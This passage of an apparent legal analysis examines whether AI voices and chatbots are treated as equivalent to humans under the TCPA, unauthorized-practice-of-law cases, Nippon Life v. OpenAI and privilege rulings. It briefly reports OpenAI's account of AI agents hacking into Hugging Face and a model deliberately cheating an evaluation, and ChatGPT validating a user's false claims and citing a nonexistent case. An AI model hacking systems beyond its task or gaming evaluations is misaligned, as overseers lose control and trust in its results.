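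An AI voice that composes its replies during the call is probably not "prerecorded", unless the system plays stored clips. Larkfield would still have to argue that the voice is not "artificial" either. The strongest version of that argument is that courts often read neighbouring words in a statute as having related meanings. A recording always delivers fixed content, so "artificial" could mean a synthetic voice that reads out a fixed script, and the word would still not be redundant. The rule for home lines also refers to a voice used "to deliver a message", which arguably suggests one-way communication.

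The argument has several weaknesses that together probably defeat it. The phrase "to deliver a message" does not appear in the mobile phone rule, which Larkfield needs to escape. More importantly, "artificial" describes the voice, and Larkfield's evidence is about the conversation. A synthetic voice is still artificial when it answers questions well, just as an artificial flower is still artificial when people can't tell it from a real one. Appealing to what the words meant in 1991 doesn't help much either, because speech synthesizers already existed then.

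Congress had already written an equivalence standard into law in 1990, a year before the TCPA, when it required that people with hearing or speech disabilities have telephone services "functionally equivalent" to those other people have. It put no such standard in the TCPA, and instead gave the FCC the power to make exemptions.

Even a judge sympathetic to the equivalence claim would face a practical difficulty. A company has to know before it dials whether it needs consent, but how closely the call resembles a conversation with a person becomes clear only afterwards and may depend on what the customer asks. An AI system might handle nine questions as well as a live agent would, then misunderstand a request to stop.

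The law is less certain when a human and a machine share the speaking. In 2023 the FCC asked whether software that changes a live speaker's voice always produces an artificial one. Its 2024 reasoning suggests that it does not, since a person is speaking, but the agency never answered directly. If a person reads aloud words that an AI system wrote, the voice is live. TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026) describes a decision that dismissed a voice claim because the only voice the plaintiff identified, apart from his own, was the live voice of a caller named Ram. The TCPA's voice rule depends on how the voice is produced, regardless of who wrote the words. The rule still limits call volume to some extent, because a company that hires people to read an AI's script has to pay them for every conversation.

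### Calls that a person begins

A company might do better with an argument that doesn't depend on whether an AI voice is equivalent to a human. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a case in which a live operator played a recording partway through a call to a mobile phone. The court held that this did not violate the TCPA. It reasoned that to "make" a call means to dial, place or initiate it, so a live operator's call does not become illegal when a recording is played later.

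If other courts extend this reasoning to AI, a Larkfield employee could say hello and then hand the customer to the software. The FCC's soundboard decision does not clearly forbid this, because it concerned calls initiated with a recorded voice. In the NorthStar campaign, for instance, people first heard a recording of "Amy". In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, the Ninth Circuit also looked at how a call begins. According to Troutman's *Ninth Circuit Holds that Texts Are “Calls” Under the TCPA* (2026), it held that a text with an attached video that plays only if the recipient presses a button does not initiate a call using a recorded voice.

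The Illinois reading fits the word "make", but a call that switches to an artificial voice in its second minute can also naturally be said to use one. Under that reading, one worker could open hundreds of calls a day, spend five seconds on each and leave the selling to software, which is close to what the soundboard industry wanted. A court that considers the Act's purpose has good reason to resist this reading, at least where the human greeting is there only to get around the rule.

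The person called also has to show that the voice was not human. Plaintiffs usually point to repetition. TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas let a claim proceed over near-identical voicemails, some cut off mid-sentence. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* describes a similar case, in which three calls with the same generic pitch came at exactly the same time on three different days. The judge found this enough for the suit to continue, but removed the claim for triple damages because the plaintiff had not shown that the caller acted knowingly.

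Conversational AI makes this kind of evidence scarcer because it can word each call differently, use the customer's name and respond to what they say. A person who suspects an AI caller may have little evidence until a court orders the company to hand over its records, and someone who is completely fooled will never sue. The FCC's proposed announcement at the start of each call would help, since leaving it out would be a violation that is easy to check against a recording.

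### Text messages written by AI

*Lowry v. OpenAI* is a complaint over AI-written text messages rather than AI speech. A plaintiff who relies on the TCPA's voice provisions has to explain how a text message counts as a voice. The Ninth Circuit held in *Trim* that a voice has to be audible. In June 2026 a federal court in Texas likewise dismissed a claim over what the plaintiff called "pre-recorded text messages", according to TCPAWorld's *CASE DISMISSED* (2026). The Texas decision is weak support because the plaintiff had no lawyer and never replied to the motion to dismiss.

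The FCC's 2024 proposal would cover AI-written texts only if they are sent with an automatic dialling system, and few systems have met that definition since *Facebook v. Duguid*. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance objected that it would be hard to determine how much of a text AI must write before the rule applies. Under the TCPA's voice provisions, a company that has AI write its marketing texts has the same duties to the recipient as one that employs a copywriter.

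## Legal document software before chatbots

Makers of legal software have relied since the 1990s on the claim that they sell only a tool, while companies that use AI to make phone calls benefit from comparing their systems to people.

### What the laws forbid

In most US states, it is a crime to provide legal services without a licence, which is called the unauthorized practice of law. States define those services differently. Spahn (2018), in *Is Your Artificial Intelligence Guilty of the Unauthorized Practice of Law*, finds that most definitions cover appearing in court, drafting documents that affect people's rights, and giving legal advice. The American Bar Association proposed a model definition in 2002 and abandoned it the next year.

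The stated purpose of these laws is to protect the public from unqualified advisers. Clients can rarely judge legal work for themselves, and a badly drafted will may fail only after the person who signed it has died. The laws also shield lawyers from cheaper competitors that many customers would welcome. *Unauthorized Practice of Law Claims Against* (2019), an article on suits against the document company LegalZoom, cites a poll in which 76% of respondents aged 18 to 54 were willing to use online legal services to save money.

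Courts usually distinguish general legal information, which anyone may publish, from the application of law to one person's facts. In *Oregon State Bar v. Gilchrist* (1975), two men without law licences sold divorce kits containing blank forms and a manual that used an invented couple as its example. Oregon's Supreme Court let them sell the kits but not advise individual buyers. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *I see advertising for legal forms, documents*, a non-lawyer there may sell forms, general instructions and typing services, but may not choose a form for a customer or decide where information goes on it. An advisory opinion from a board of the Supreme Court of Ohio also treats selecting a form for someone as legal practice.

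Software that asks users questions is hard to place on either side of this line. Its author writes one set of instructions for everybody, as the author of a manual does, but each user gets a document based on their answers.

### Quicken Family Lawyer in Texas

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with over 100 legal forms, including leases, premarital agreements and seven kinds of will. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Unauthorized Practice Of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, the packaging promised that the program would "interview you in a logical order, tailoring documents to your situation". A disclaimer appeared on the screen at first use, but not on the box. A committee that the Texas Supreme Court appoints to enforce the state's licensing law sued to stop the sales.

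Parsons argued that practising law requires personal contact between the adviser and the customer, and that banning the program would violate its right to free speech. Judge Barefoot Sanders rejected both arguments in January 1999. The Texas statute covered any service "requiring the use of legal skill or knowledge" and did not mention personal contact. He found that a program that selected and completed forms for users provided such a service. According to PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a summary for law students, he treated the statute as a regulation of professional conduct that limited expression no more than necessary. He permanently barred Parsons from selling the program in Texas.

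The ban lasted about five months. Texas legislators were already considering a bill to exempt self-help materials, and the House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) sets out the arguments on each side. Supporters said that programs contain the same information as books in a more convenient form, and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about them. Opponents wanted the licence requirements for live attorneys to apply also to "cyber lawyers", interactive videos in which a lawyer or an actor questions the user and gives an opinion on the answers. They also noted that customers harmed by a program could not turn to the courts or the State Bar, as clients of an incompetent attorney can.

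The supporters won, and under the amended statute the practice of law does not include selling software that "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. In June 1999 the Fifth Circuit set aside the injunction because of this change in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc*, without deciding whether Sanders had read the old law correctly. The exemption remains in force, and TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases* lists websites among the products it covers.

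The legislature had accepted the claim that software does the same job as a self-help book. But the exemption depends on the warning label and sets no limit on how closely the program may tailor its answers to the user. One group of critics objected that a seller could print the warning and still claim elsewhere on the packaging that the product replaces a lawyer.

### Bankruptcy software that chose for the customer

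Frankfort Digital Services, whose owner was not a lawyer, sold access to websites that prepared bankruptcy petitions. It advertised its program as "an expert system" that "knows the law". In 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 for 60 days of access and typed in his debts, income and property. The program produced a complete set of forms, including a claim that some of his property was protected from creditors under a section of California law that he had not chosen.

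The program also put the claim that it was only a tool into Reynoso's own court papers. Where the forms asked about payments to anyone who had helped with the bankruptcy, the software supplied a statement that he had prepared everything himself, "without any human intervention other than mine". The statement did not mention the $219. The trustee handling his case noticed errors in the petition, questioned him and learned about the website.

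Federal law regulates any "person", other than an attorney or an attorney's employee, who prepares bankruptcy documents for pay. Frankfort argued that it had only created and owned a program that customers used to prepare their own forms. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *In re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) because the software reworded customers' answers and determined where they went. The court added that the bankruptcy statute defines "person" to include corporations.

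The court also held that, under California law, Frankfort had practised law without a licence. The company had advertised legal expertise, and its program had gone far beyond typing by selecting exemptions and supplying legal citations. Taking these features together, the judges wrote that the system offered "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". They upheld fines, an injunction and an order to refund the previous year's customers in the Northern District of California. The lower court had found the service practically worthless, and Frankfort had not contested that finding.

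The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Can Software Be a Bankruptcy Petition Preparer* concludes that delivering legal advice through software is no defence. That is right about software like Frankfort's, but in a footnote to *Reynoso* the judges expressed no view on whether "software alone, or other types of programs" would constitute the practice of law. A company whose program did similar work without the boasts could therefore argue that the decision does not apply to it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* raises a version of that question about ChatGPT.

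### The people behind LegalZoom's website

LegalZoom was much more careful. Its advertisements said it was not a law firm, and it told its customer-service staff they would be fired if they gave legal advice. Customers could download blank forms, which nobody challenged, or answer an online questionnaire and have the company prepare a document. Todd Janson paid $121.95 for a will and joined other Missouri customers in a class action, arguing that the document-preparation service was unauthorized practice of law.

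*Janson v. Legalzoom.com, Inc* (2011), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes the process in detail:

1. The customer answers questions, and the software skips those that do not apply. Someone without children, for example, sees no questions about bequests to children.
2. An employee checks the answers for spelling, completeness and consistent names and addresses, and contacts the customer about any errors.
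3. The software inserts the answers into a template written by attorneys licensed outside Missouri, and removes the sections that do not apply.
4. An employee corrects the formatting, prints the document and posts it.

LegalZoom told the court that it "simply uses computer rather than paper technology" for something Missouri's Supreme Court had long allowed. Two Missouri customers who gave the same answers would receive identical documents, and on this evidence the comparison with a printed form was a good one. The company's vice president, Ken Friedman, said in Fortune's *Can software practice law* (2011) that so few people had challenged the service because it harmed no one.

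Judge Nanette Laughrey compared the service with a lawyer instead. *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as seeing "little or no difference" between LegalZoom's process and a lawyer who asks a client questions and then prepares a document from the answers. In her view, using a computer program rather than a pen did not change "the essence of this transaction". One LegalZoom commercial supported the comparison by promising that after a few simple questions "LegalZoom takes over", and that "real helpful people" would file the document.

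But Laughrey also found that the service went beyond self-help because LegalZoom's employees programmed the software and reviewed the documents. Hadfield (2011), in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law*, points out that the reviewers looked for things like spelling errors and did not check whether a customer had made a poor choice. If these reviewers made the service illegal, LegalZoom could have improved its legal position by dismissing them, even though its customers' documents would then have contained more spelling errors. If the programmers made it illegal, the ruling reaches practically every program that turns a user's answers into a legal document, because people write all such programs. Adams Drafting's *LegalZoom and the Slippery Slope of Unauthorized-Practice-of-Law Analysis* also finds the reasoning unpersuasive, including the attempt to distinguish an online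 service from a printed kit.

Laughrey ruled for LegalZoom only on patent and trademark applications, where federal law displaces the state's rules. The company then settled with the class, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

### Work that a machine could do

*Lola v. Skadden* concerned overtime pay, not the sale of software. David Lola, a lawyer with a California licence, lived in North Carolina and spent fifteen months reviewing documents for the law firm Skadden through a staffing agency. He earned $25 an hour for 45 to 55 hours a week, without a higher rate for overtime. Federal law exempts employers from paying overtime to licensed lawyers who are "actually engaged in the practice" of law, so here the employer wanted the work to count as legal practice and Lola did not.

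Lola alleged that he only searched for terms others had chosen, sorted documents into categories others had defined, and sometimes blacked out passages by following set instructions. The trial judge dismissed the suit, reasoning that all document review is the practice of law in North Carolina. In July 2015, the Second Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Lola v. Skadden, Arps, Slate, Meagher & Flom*. It read North Carolina law as requiring "at least a modicum of independent legal judgment" for work to count as practising law, and found that Lola had plausibly described work involving none. The judges wrote that a fair reading of his complaint was that "he provided services that a machine could have provided". They noted that both sides had agreed at oral argument that someone doing tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practising law.

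The case settled that December for $75,000, shared among Lola and two other lawyers, according to Farrell Fritz's *In Parallel Case to Lola v. Skadden Arps* (2016). Another firm, Quinn Emanuel, won a similar suit against it.

The remark about machines drew attention beyond employment law. *The U.S. Appellate Case* (2019), a post on a blog for people who prepare legal documents without a law licence, described it as a possible defence for these preparers, whose work regulators often investigate. Simon, Lindsay and colleagues (2018) devoted an article to the remark's long-term effect on lawyers' monopoly.

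Taken literally, the remark makes the scope of legal practice depend on what software can do. Sorting documents by search term would fall outside the practice of law because software can do it, and drafting a lease would fall outside once software could do that without help. The test depends on the task rather than on who performs it, so it would exempt people as well as programs. Once a machine could write a will unaided, an unlicensed person who wrote one by hand would no longer be practising law, even if they did it much worse than the machine.

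The test also needs a standard of quality. A simple program can already produce a bad will, so if bad work counts, little legal drafting is left to regulate. If the work has to match a lawyer's, software escapes regulation once it becomes competent. That result has some logic, since the laws are meant to keep out incompetent help, but the state also uses licensing to check competence. Under the *Lola* test, a company could declare its own program good enough without anyone examining it first.

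There are good reasons not to read the case this way. The judges were deciding who must receive overtime pay, and did not have to consider how to protect people who buy legal help. They were also ruling on a motion to dismiss, so they had to accept Lola's description of his work as true. The parties had agreed on the point about machines, and neither had a reason to consider how it would apply to future software. The court's standard was whether the work required legal judgment, and in 2015 "a machine" was a natural shorthand for work that required none. Work that requires judgment does not become mechanical because software can later do it.

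*Reynoso* supports this narrower reading. The Ninth Circuit treated the Frankfort program's choice of Reynoso's exemptions as evidence of unauthorized practice, although under the literal *Lola* test that choice would not have been legal work because the program made it without human help. The two courts applied the laws of different states, but neither suggested that a task stops being legal work once a computer can do it.

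### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay, a subscription service that used a chatbot to generate legal documents, claimed in its advertising to be equivalent to a human lawyer. It called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and said customers could "sue anyone" at the press of a button. Its website also displayed a quotation that compared it favourably with human lawyers, which it attributed to the Los Angeles Times but which a high-school student had written for a section of the paper's website that publishes young people's work.

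The FTC announced its case in September 2024. Its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, alleges that the service worked nothing like a lawyer. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault entered a short phrase describing it. The chatbot asked for further questions or concerns, gave the same irrelevant reply to each, and produced a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay had connected its service to ChatGPT but had not tested whether its legal features worked as a human lawyer does, and had hired no attorneys to check the documents and advice.

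The State Bar of California had been investigating the company for the unauthorized practice of law since 2021. In January 2022 its chief executive promised the Bar that it would stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the advertisements continued. The Bar sent a cease-and-desist notice in June 2023.

The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, so it did not have to settle whether DoNotPay had practised law. The main question was whether the company had evidence for its claim to operate like a human lawyer. The FTC also charged it with advertising features that did not exist, such as a tool to find legal violations on a business's website using only an email address.

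DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has reliable evidence. The evidence requirement covers all "professional services", which the order defines as certain skilled activities "traditionally performed by a natural person", such as medicine and accounting. A company under such an order can still argue that its software is equivalent to a professional, but it needs reliable evidence before telling customers so.

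Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted for the complaint, but in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) he stressed that the FTC does not enforce state licensing laws. He also doubted that the public would benefit from aggressively protecting "lawyers' monopoly on legal services" from a system that gave accurate advice.

The order regulates what DoNotPay claims about its service but does not forbid it from generating legal documents. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to add requirements, including mandatory disclaimers and independent audits. The FTC refused, saying the ban on unsupported claims was sufficient. This approach works against sellers that exaggerate what their products can do. If DoNotPay had sold the same half-page letters as untested templates, the main charge would have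 had no basis, and a customer with a useless letter would have had to rely on state law.

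## ChatGPT and the practice of law

The companies in the earlier software cases built their products for legal work, but OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot and does not call it a lawyer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a federal lawsuit in Chicago, is among the first cases over whether a company practises law when its general-purpose chatbot drafts someone's court papers.

### A settled claim and the filings that followed

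Graciela Dela Torre had disability cover through her employer's group policy, and the insurer stopped her benefits in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she settled, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The judge dismissed the suit "with prejudice", so she could not bring it again. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) describes what happened when she changed her mind in the complaint it filed against OpenAI on 4 March 2026.

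In January 2025 she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that she had signed a release and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot answered that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. In it, she argued that her former lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the settlement's terms only later. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

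By then she had started a second suit, against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon to it. Nippon says she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the first case, and 44 motions, memoranda and similar papers in the second, plus 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. When the judge gave Nippon's lawyer more time because he had been hurt in an accident, Dela Torre asked for proof of his injuries. One filing cited a 2013 decision that does not exist, and the complaint includes a screenshot in which ChatGPT summarises the same decision under the same citation. She has told the court that she regards ChatGPT as a tool for people without a lawyer.

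Nippon makes three claims:

1. *Interference with a contract.* OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it.
2. *Abuse of process.* Dela Torre used court procedure to punish Nippon, and OpenAI helped her do it.
3. *Unlicensed practice of law.* OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted legal papers in Illinois without a licence.

It wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It has also asked the court to order OpenAI to stop helping Dela Torre and to stop practising law in Illinois.

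### OpenAI's motion to dismiss

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. A motion of this kind argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every fact it alleges were true. Drawing on the passages quoted by RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* and by Kalish, the argument has five steps:

1. The licensing law restrains persons, and ChatGPT "is not a person".
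2. ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", so it cannot practise law.
3. It produces text by predicting the most appropriate sequence of words from its training.
4. Software that works this way cannot know about a settlement or intend anyone to break it, so the claims of interference and abuse of process also fail.
5. That leaves only what Dela Torre did. She had a right to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments.

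Step 3 describes ChatGPT in nearly the same words as Nippon's complaint. This was shrewd, because the plaintiff itself had supplied the fact OpenAI most wanted.

Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Its wording echoes the definition the Illinois Supreme Court used in 1931 when it held a bank in contempt for practising law, which covers any service that "requires the use of any degree of legal knowledge or skill". The test depends on what the work requires, regardless of whether the provider has the skill. The law is meant to stop people without a licence from drafting hopeless wills, even though they have very little legal skill.

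Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting it both ways, because the same filing praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that "advances access to justice". This is not quite a contradiction, since a law library also advances access to justice without having any legal knowledge. But a library does not read a lawyer's letter and then write a motion against his advice.

Step 5 is OpenAI's best point, since states have long let people represent themselves with the help of books and blank forms. However, Kalish notes that the exemption covers only people who represent themselves. A friend without a licence who drafted the same motions for Dela Torre would break the law. Step 5 therefore works only if ChatGPT is more like a book than like that friend, and the two sides disagree about that.

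### Nippon's reply

Nippon answers that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It argues that the company's choices show intent, saying that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to keep people engaged, which encouraged Dela Torre to keep fighting, and that it knew about her chats because it monitors how people use the service.

The monitoring argument seems weak. Nippon alleges that automated systems scan conversations and that human reviewers check some outputs, but it does not allege that any employee read hers. Wanting users to keep typing is also very different from wanting one of them to break a particular contract. Nippon cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit sent back for trial a similar claim against the maker of a program that played an online game automatically. But the game company's rules forbade such programs, so every sale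 helped a player break them, whereas ChatGPT has many uses that break no one's contract.

Nippon's second answer is that the software itself behaves as though it had intentions. It cites legal scholars who find that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise without human correction, which the law traditionally treats as signs of intent. OpenAI replies that persistence is not enough, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. Nippon then cites OpenAI's own statements about an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and written that a model acted deliberately to "cheat the evaluation".

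These statements somewhat weaken steps 3 and 4, because OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "does not and cannot" have the necessary knowledge and intent. A system that predicts words can evidently also pursue a goal through many steps, so the fact that ChatGPT predicts words does not settle whether it can have knowledge or intent. The statements are much weaker evidence about Dela Torre's use of ChatGPT. They concern agents working on a task OpenAI had set them, whereas she was using a consumer chatbot in January 2025, and nothing in them suggests that the chatbot had any aim regarding Nippon. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint also generally considers only the complaint.

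### The software and the company behind it

The Indiana Lawyer's *Can ChatGPT practice law?* lists first among its open questions how an AI can be sued for practising law illegally. The defendants in this case are two Delaware corporations, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not an AI. The word "person" in the licensing law conflates whether ChatGPT can practise law with whether OpenAI can practise law through ChatGPT.

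ChatGPT itself almost certainly cannot practise law. It is not a legal person, cannot obtain a licence and cannot be punished for contempt of court, the penalty under the Illinois law. OpenAI would gain little by winning this point. Nippon's complaint adds to the confusion by alleging in one sentence that ChatGPT "engaged in the practice of law" and in the next that OpenAI is guilty of it. The complaint also stresses that ChatGPT has not been admitted to the Illinois bar, despite scoring 297 on the bar exam, but ChatGPT's lack of admission is irrelevant if OpenAI is the practitioner.

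On the second question, "not a person" is no defence. Under a general Illinois statute, "person" may include corporations, and the company that sold the bankruptcy software in *Reynoso* lost a similar argument in the Ninth Circuit. OpenAI could instead argue that it supplied a general machine and that Dela Torre made the motion with it, as she might have on a word processor. In the earlier cases, people at the company wrote the templates or rules that determined what each customer received, whereas nobody at OpenAI decided that Dela Torre should accuse her lawyer of coercion.

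A word processor does not propose legal grounds, but Nippon alleges that ChatGPT selected two provisions of the federal rules on reopening judgments, applied them to the user's story, and added a statement of facts and a request for relief. The Illinois Supreme Court has defined the practice of law by the work done, including preparing pleadings and "all advice to clients". The statute also covers people who provide legal services "directly or indirectly". If its allegations are true, Nippon has the stronger argument on this second question, though OpenAI could dispute that a ChatGPT user is a client.

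Nippon relies on the Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s and forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. The Act's wording complicates the claim, because its reference to anyone holding "himself or herself" out as a provider of legal services suggests a human being. Kalish describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief signed by an unlicensed agent. The court saw the Act as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

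The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 banned corporations from providing legal services after companies had begun competing with lawyers for legal work. Applying it would avoid the argument over whether ChatGPT is a person, because OpenAI is plainly a corporation, but would leave the harder question of whether ChatGPT's output is a legal service. Nippon has not explained why it left the Act out. One possible reason is that the Attorney Act lists actual damages among its remedies.

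### What a ruling would settle

The motion to dismiss was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, and no ruling had come to light by early December.

If the judge dismisses the licensing claim because ChatGPT is not a person, the decision will settle little about companies, and another plaintiff could sue on the same facts under the 1917 Act. Nippon might do so itself, since federal judges often let a plaintiff amend a complaint after a first dismissal. If the judge finds that OpenAI did not intend to interfere with the settlement, that would defeat the contract claim without deciding whether drafting the motions was legal practice.

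If the judge lets the case go on, Nippon will have shown only that its allegations would be enough if proved. It would then get access to some of OpenAI's records, which might show what the company knew. A final victory would matter much more, because Nippon wants an injunction against practising law in Illinois, which would force OpenAI to work out which answers it could still give there. On appeal, the Seventh Circuit could refer the question of what the Illinois licensing law means to the Illinois Supreme Court, which has the final say on it.

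The abuse-of-process claim might survive even if the licensing claim fails. The National Law Review points out that a court could accept it without deciding whether a bot can practise law, and says Nippon need only show that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings. This understates what Nippon has to prove, because Illinois law requires an ulterior purpose, and the cases Nippon cites on accomplices mostly concern people who knowingly took part.

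### Two decisions about confidential chats

Whether AI counts as a lawyer, a person or a tool also affects whether users can withhold their conversations with it from the opposing party in a court case. Two federal judges reached opposite results on this question on 10 February 2026.

Prosecutors in New York accuse Bradley Heppner, a former company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports outlining his defence. FBI agents seized about thirty-one of these documents when they arrested him. His lawyers invoked attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

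In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both arguments for treating Heppner's chats with Claude as privileged. Claude is not an attorney, and he considered this enough to defeat the privilege. He thought that comparing Claude to a word processor, to make its not being a lawyer irrelevant, only weakened Heppner's case, because typing a document does not make it privileged and a privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". He also found that the chats were not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to governments. The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. If they had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have worked like a trained professional who assists a lawyer. That leaves room for a narrow treat-as-human claim, in which software gets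 the protection a human assistant would have had.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), Sohyon Warner represented herself in an employment case against Gilbarco, which demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, she answered that she had used ChatGPT only to help draft text, and that the company could not discover "what I think". Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused Gilbarco's demand and held that the work-product doctrine protected her material. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his reason that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He added that if uploading text to an AI program gave up the protection, the doctrine would mean nothing "in nearly every modern drafting environment".

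Describing AI as a mere tool helped Warner but not Heppner, mostly because their circumstances differed. Warner was acting as her own lawyer, so her notes were in effect a lawyer's notes. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* adds that in her region a litigant loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, and concludes that the two decisions do not conflict. That slightly overstates their agreement, because Rakoff expressly disagreed with an earlier New York decision that had protected a client's own material. People who have a lawyer and consult a chatbot on their own initiative may therefore still get different answers in different courts.

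Patti's phrase, like OpenAI's motion, also leaves out the company behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT may not be a person, but OpenAI is a legal person, and it received what Warner typed. Rakoff did consider the company and its privacy policy. Patti's result can stand without the phrase, because OpenAI was not Warner's opponent.

Dela Torre's case falls between the two. She uploaded a letter from a lawyer who was still representing her, so under Rakoff's reasoning she may have given up the privilege on it. Everything she drafted after dismissing him looks more like Warner's material.

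### Cheap help and who pays for it

The best reason to leave chatbots alone is that many people would otherwise have no legal help. Kalish cites two recent studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. If Illinois forced OpenAI to refuse legal questions, it would take help away from people like Warner to stop people like Dela Torre, and OpenAI can't easily tell them apart. Courts can already reject bad filings and penalise whoever signs them.

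*Designed to Cross* treats Dela Torre as effectively unrepresented, and finds it ironic that a well-advised insurer is suing because she used the only legal help she could get. But she had a lawyer, and he had given her the right answer. According to Nippon, ChatGPT led her to reject it. Her case is weak support for the access-to-justice argument and a fair example of why lawyers are licensed. If OpenAI's argument succeeds, she will also lack the remedies she would have against a lawyer who advised her so badly. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, warns in *The practice nobody licensed* (2026) that if nobody is responsible when AI practises law, "we might be abolishing our profession".

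AI-drafted filings also burden opponents and courts. Nippon argues that a person with injured hands and no legal training could not have produced so many papers unaided. The effort of writing a motion used to limit how many one litigant could file, much as wages limit how many sales calls a company can make. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* says that AI drafts can look legally sophisticated while containing serious errors. Someone still has to read and answer them, and Nippon says this cost it about $300,000.

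OpenAI changed its rules on 29 October 2025 to forbid using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Designed to Cross dismisses such terms as a disclaimer and proposes that chatbots have hard-coded refusals to state legal conclusions about a particular user's situation. It argues that ChatGPT crossed the line when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. But telling her that he was right would also have been a legal conclusion about her situation. Under this rule, a chatbot could not have told her that her case was over, even though that might have saved everyone trouble.

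### New York's bill on chatbots that act as professionals

New York legislators have proposed settling the "person" question by statute. State Senator Gonzalez introduced Senate Bill S7263 in April 2025, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) amends it and adds three sponsors. The bill's official title refers to chatbots "impersonating certain licensed professionals". Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* explains that a proprietor could not let a chatbot give a "substantive" response that would be unauthorised practice if a human gave it. People could sue for the damage.

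The bill uses a functional equivalence claim against OpenAI. The company could no longer reply that ChatGPT is not a person, because the judge would have to imagine that a person had spoken. The duty would fall on whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not on a developer that only licenses the underlying technology to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be responsible for ChatGPT but not for a legal service that another company had built on its models. The covered professions include medicine and engineering as well as law.

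The bill goes much further than its title suggests, since a chatbot could state in every message that it is not a lawyer and still break the rule by answering the question. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepts that a bot that invents a bar number is a real problem, but objects that the bill leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The criticism is fair, although courts have had to guess at the same boundary for human advisers for about a century. With chatbots, more answers would count as professional practice, because a general chatbot gives legal and medical replies all day.

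The bill would also require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI program. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reports that the notice would have to be at least as large as the largest other text on the website. Unlike the Texas law of 1999, which exempts legal software that carries a warning, the bill as introduced would not let a company escape liability merely by giving this notice.

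By the summer of 2026 the amended bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, and it will lapse if it does not pass by the end of the year, when the session ends. The bill relies on lawsuits for actual damages, which would limit its effect somewhat. A chatbot that had correctly told Dela Torre to accept her lawyer's advice would have broken the rule, but she would have had no loss to sue over.

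## Medical software as a clinician's tool or as a practitioner

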